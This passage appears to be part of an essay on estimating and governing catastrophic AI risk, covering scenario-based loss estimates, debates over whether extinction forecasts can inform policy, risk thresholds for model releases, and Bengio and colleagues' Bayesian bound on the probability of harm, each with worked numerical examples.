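The scenario method tends to select attacks that resemble past ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on disasters that nobody has thought of. It divides possible events into those that have occurred, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet, and proposes a procedure for imagining events in the last group.

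One team writes a detailed account of a hypothetical disaster, including who does what, in what order, and what could have stopped it. A separate group with insurance experience then estimates how often such a disaster would happen and how much damage it would do. The first team adds the result to the estimate from observed events, publishes both, and writes the next scenario.

Their model for this is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary terrorist attack. In one case, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The insurers aren't asked how likely the attack is. They would have much less to go on in estimating that, especially since an attack with exactly those details will almost certainly never happen. They would have to decide which broader class of attacks the scenario represents.

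A simple calculation shows the case for the proposal. Suppose observed kinds of incident cause an expected harm of 5 a year. The insurers judge that an imagined disaster has a 1 per cent chance per year and would do 1,000 units of damage, which adds 10. An analyst who considers only 20 per cent of this imagined risk arrives at 7 instead of 15. In the notation of Carpenter and colleagues, the shortfall is

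$$(1-\pi)\,\hat{\lambda}\,\hat{\xi} = 0.8 \times 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 8,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the imagined risk that the analyst notices anyway, $\hat{\lambda}$ the estimated frequency and $\hat{\xi}$ the estimated damage.

This formula measures the shortfall against the insurers' estimate, not the true expected harm. If the disaster's true probability were 1 in 10,000, expected harm would be 5.1, and the analyst who ignored most of the story would be closer. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of losses that have not happened cannot be checked against reality. When they add errors to their model, they assume the errors average zero, which makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. But a vivid story could easily lead everyone to overestimate the same risk. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and insurers independent, which may help.

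### Checking the estimates

Agreement between two methods is weak support for either, because both could be wrong. SaferAI's researchers plan a stronger test, in which they publish predictions before someone runs an experiment comparing attackers' success with and without AI. They also hope to use data from security companies. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. If no such increase appeared, the model would need revision.

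An increase would be harder to interpret. AI models, defences and criminal habits all change at once, so an analyst could not easily attribute the increase to one level of AI ability. Predicting each stage's success rate would be a better test than predicting total damage, because fewer other changes affect success rates.

Probability estimates for imagined disasters are easier to check as a large group than one at a time. Suppose insurers give each of 50 independent disasters a 1 per cent chance per year. They would then expect one disaster every two years on average. If none occurred in six years, they would have reason to lower their estimates, which imply only about a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of such a quiet period. If each disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, the same test would take 600 years. Even a successful test would show only that the estimates were right on the whole, and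 most of the expected damage might come from two or three of the 50 disasters.

Researchers could also give the insurers accounts of real incidents they don't know about and compare the insurers' loss estimates with the actual damage. This would test how well the insurers judge the severity of incidents similar in scale to past ones.

### Acting on estimates that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Such an estimate could rest on similar past events, as in car insurance, or on a theory, as with asteroids, where astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Extinction by AI has neither basis, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting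 tournament, the median probability given for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among experienced forecasters. The 75th percentile of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the 25th percentile of the experienced forecasters' estimates.

A good track record would not identify the better forecasters, because everyday questions rarely show whether someone exaggerates tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is perfect except that he never gives a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that being 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster scores higher would require about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

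These numbers depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. That is still far more than anyone could ask about rare disasters, so the practical conclusion does not change.

Another of their arguments is less convincing. They think the logarithmic scoring rule encourages forecasters to report the high end of their range, because the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is unlimited. Under that rule, someone who gives equal weight to 1 in 100 and 1 in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1 in 200. This is near the high end, but it isn't exaggerated, because expected harm depends on the same average.

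Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns extinction and public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies with private decisions. Their argument has less force against estimates of ransomware damage, because there are at least data on past attacks. In reply to the general worry about false precision, Murray and colleagues say that published numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. An estimate of a tenfold increase in risk can turn out to be wrong, which is harder to show for "a significant increase in risk" because that phrase can mean almost anything.

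Experts can disagree widely about the risk of a release and still agree on the decision, provided their estimates all fall on the same side of the break-even point. Suppose opening a model brings 3 units of benefit and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. Opening is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of disaster by less than 0.3 percentage points. Experts whose estimates of that increase range from 0.001 to 0.1 points differ by a factor of 100, but all of their estimates favour opening. If the estimates range from 0.01 to 1 point, some favour opening and others don't. A government that refuses to use any estimate still has to allow the release or forbid it, and allowing it makes sense only if the increase is below 0.3 points, while forbidding it makes sense only if the increase is above that.

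Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue against the opposite position, that governments should wait for strong evidence before they regulate. They point out that companies choose what to disclose, that some harms are hard to measure, and that unprecedented harms have left no evidence. Governments that require a high standard of proof will therefore systematically neglect some risks. They add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

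Suppose the true added risk in the example is 1 per cent per release, and the government restricts models only after a disaster. It will allow 100 releases on average, which bring 300 in benefits and end with a loss of 1,000. But if the risk is 1 in 10,000, restricting from the start gives up 3 in benefit per release to prevent 0.1 in expected harm. A government cannot learn from the history of tobacco which of these cases it is in, because industries also ask for evidence when a risk is small.

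The two sides agree more about what to do next. Casper and colleagues mostly propose rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, independent assessments and incident reports. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal. The two sides still disagree about burdensome restrictions in the meantime, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a speculative risk can justify limits on open models.

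### Thresholds for release

A threshold sets in advance how much risk is acceptable. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues outline a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers model the risk, independent experts check the model, and a regulator compares the result with the threshold. Every industry they examined, including nuclear power and finance, combines such probabilities with fixed requirements for the worst events. They doubt that developers can yet meet equally strict requirements, because nobody fully understands how AI models work.

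Leading developers currently set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the harm it is likely to cause, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). Some, such as Meta, stop a release when a model crosses a threshold. Others, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, use thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical".

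A capability threshold is easier to apply, because a developer can test a model before release. But it doesn't distinguish a model with excellent safeguards from an equally capable one with none, so the developer needs a separate argument that the safeguards are good enough. It also cannot measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in a model. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out. The margin can determine whether a model passes. If the limit on expected harm is 10, and the estimate is 6 with a plausible range of 2 to 15, the model passes on the central estimate but fails on the upper one. A limit therefore needs a rule for which of these numbers has to stay below it. The code also accepts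 verbal ratings such as "moderate", which make this comparison impossible.

The total risk a limit allows also depends on whether it applies to each release, each developer or each kind of risk. A limit of 1 per cent per release allows an 11 per cent chance of disaster in a year with 12 independent releases. If four developers may each add 9 units of expected harm, society faces 36 units. Companies' safety frameworks mostly judge one kind of risk at a time, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to add them up.

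Murray and colleagues suggest dividing an overall limit among representative scenarios and working out how strong the safeguards have to be in each. This requires knowing what share of the total risk those scenarios account for. If they account for half, their combined limit has to be half the overall limit, but no one can measure the share that comes from events nobody has imagined. A limit also doesn't reflect benefits unless the people who set it have weighed them. The same expected harm may be acceptable for a model that helps hospitals repair their software and unacceptable for one that writes advertisements.

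### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the probability of harm that a safety system could compare with a threshold before an AI acts. They consider a list of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that the proposed action causes harm, and use data to judge how credible each theory is. In a release decision, the action would be the release.

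| Theory | Credibility given the data | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by credibility, is about 3 per cent. But if theory C is true, the probability is 50 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore pick the theory with the highest product of credibility and probability of harm, which is C, and use its 50 per cent as the bound.

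When observations are independent and come from the same distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most credible, provided it is on the list and the data can distinguish it from the others. From then on the bound is valid. The chosen theory's credibility multiplied by its probability of harm is at least as high as the same product for the true theory. Since the chosen theory is no more credible than the true one, its probability of harm must be at least as high. A developer cannot tell from this result whether it already has enough data.

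For data that are dependent or whose distribution changes, the true theory may never become the most credible. Bengio and colleagues rely on a weaker fact, which in its simplest form is

$$\Pr\left(\text{credibility of the true theory ever falls below } \delta \times \text{its initial credibility}\right) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, a developer can discard any theory whose credibility falls below 5 per cent of the lowest credibility the true theory could have started with. The highest probability of harm among the remaining theories then serves as an upper bound on the true probability. With at least 95 per cent probability, this bound holds at every point in time. The theories themselves have to describe any dependence between outcomes, such as bad months that come in runs.

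In the earlier example of a hidden condition, harm occurred in 80 per cent of months under the bad condition and 20 per cent under the good one, and the two conditions were equally likely at the start. The cutoff for discarding a condition is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. After three harmless months in a row, the credibility of the bad condition is 1/65, or about 0.015, so the developer discards it and the bound falls from 80 to 20 per cent. If the condition is bad, the chance that the developer ever discards it is 1.6 per cent, below the permitted 5 per cent.

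This works quickly because the two theories make different predictions about the months in the record. But two theories about the next model may agree completely about the past. Suppose one holds that a new ability is harmless, and the other that it will lead to disaster half the time. No earlier model had the ability, so observing earlier releases does not change the theories' relative credibility. If neither theory began below the cutoff and both fit the record well, the bound remains at 50 per cent. A developer that requires a bound below 1 per cent will not release the model until a test distinguishes the two theories. If it instead removes the second theory from its list, it can release the model immediately.
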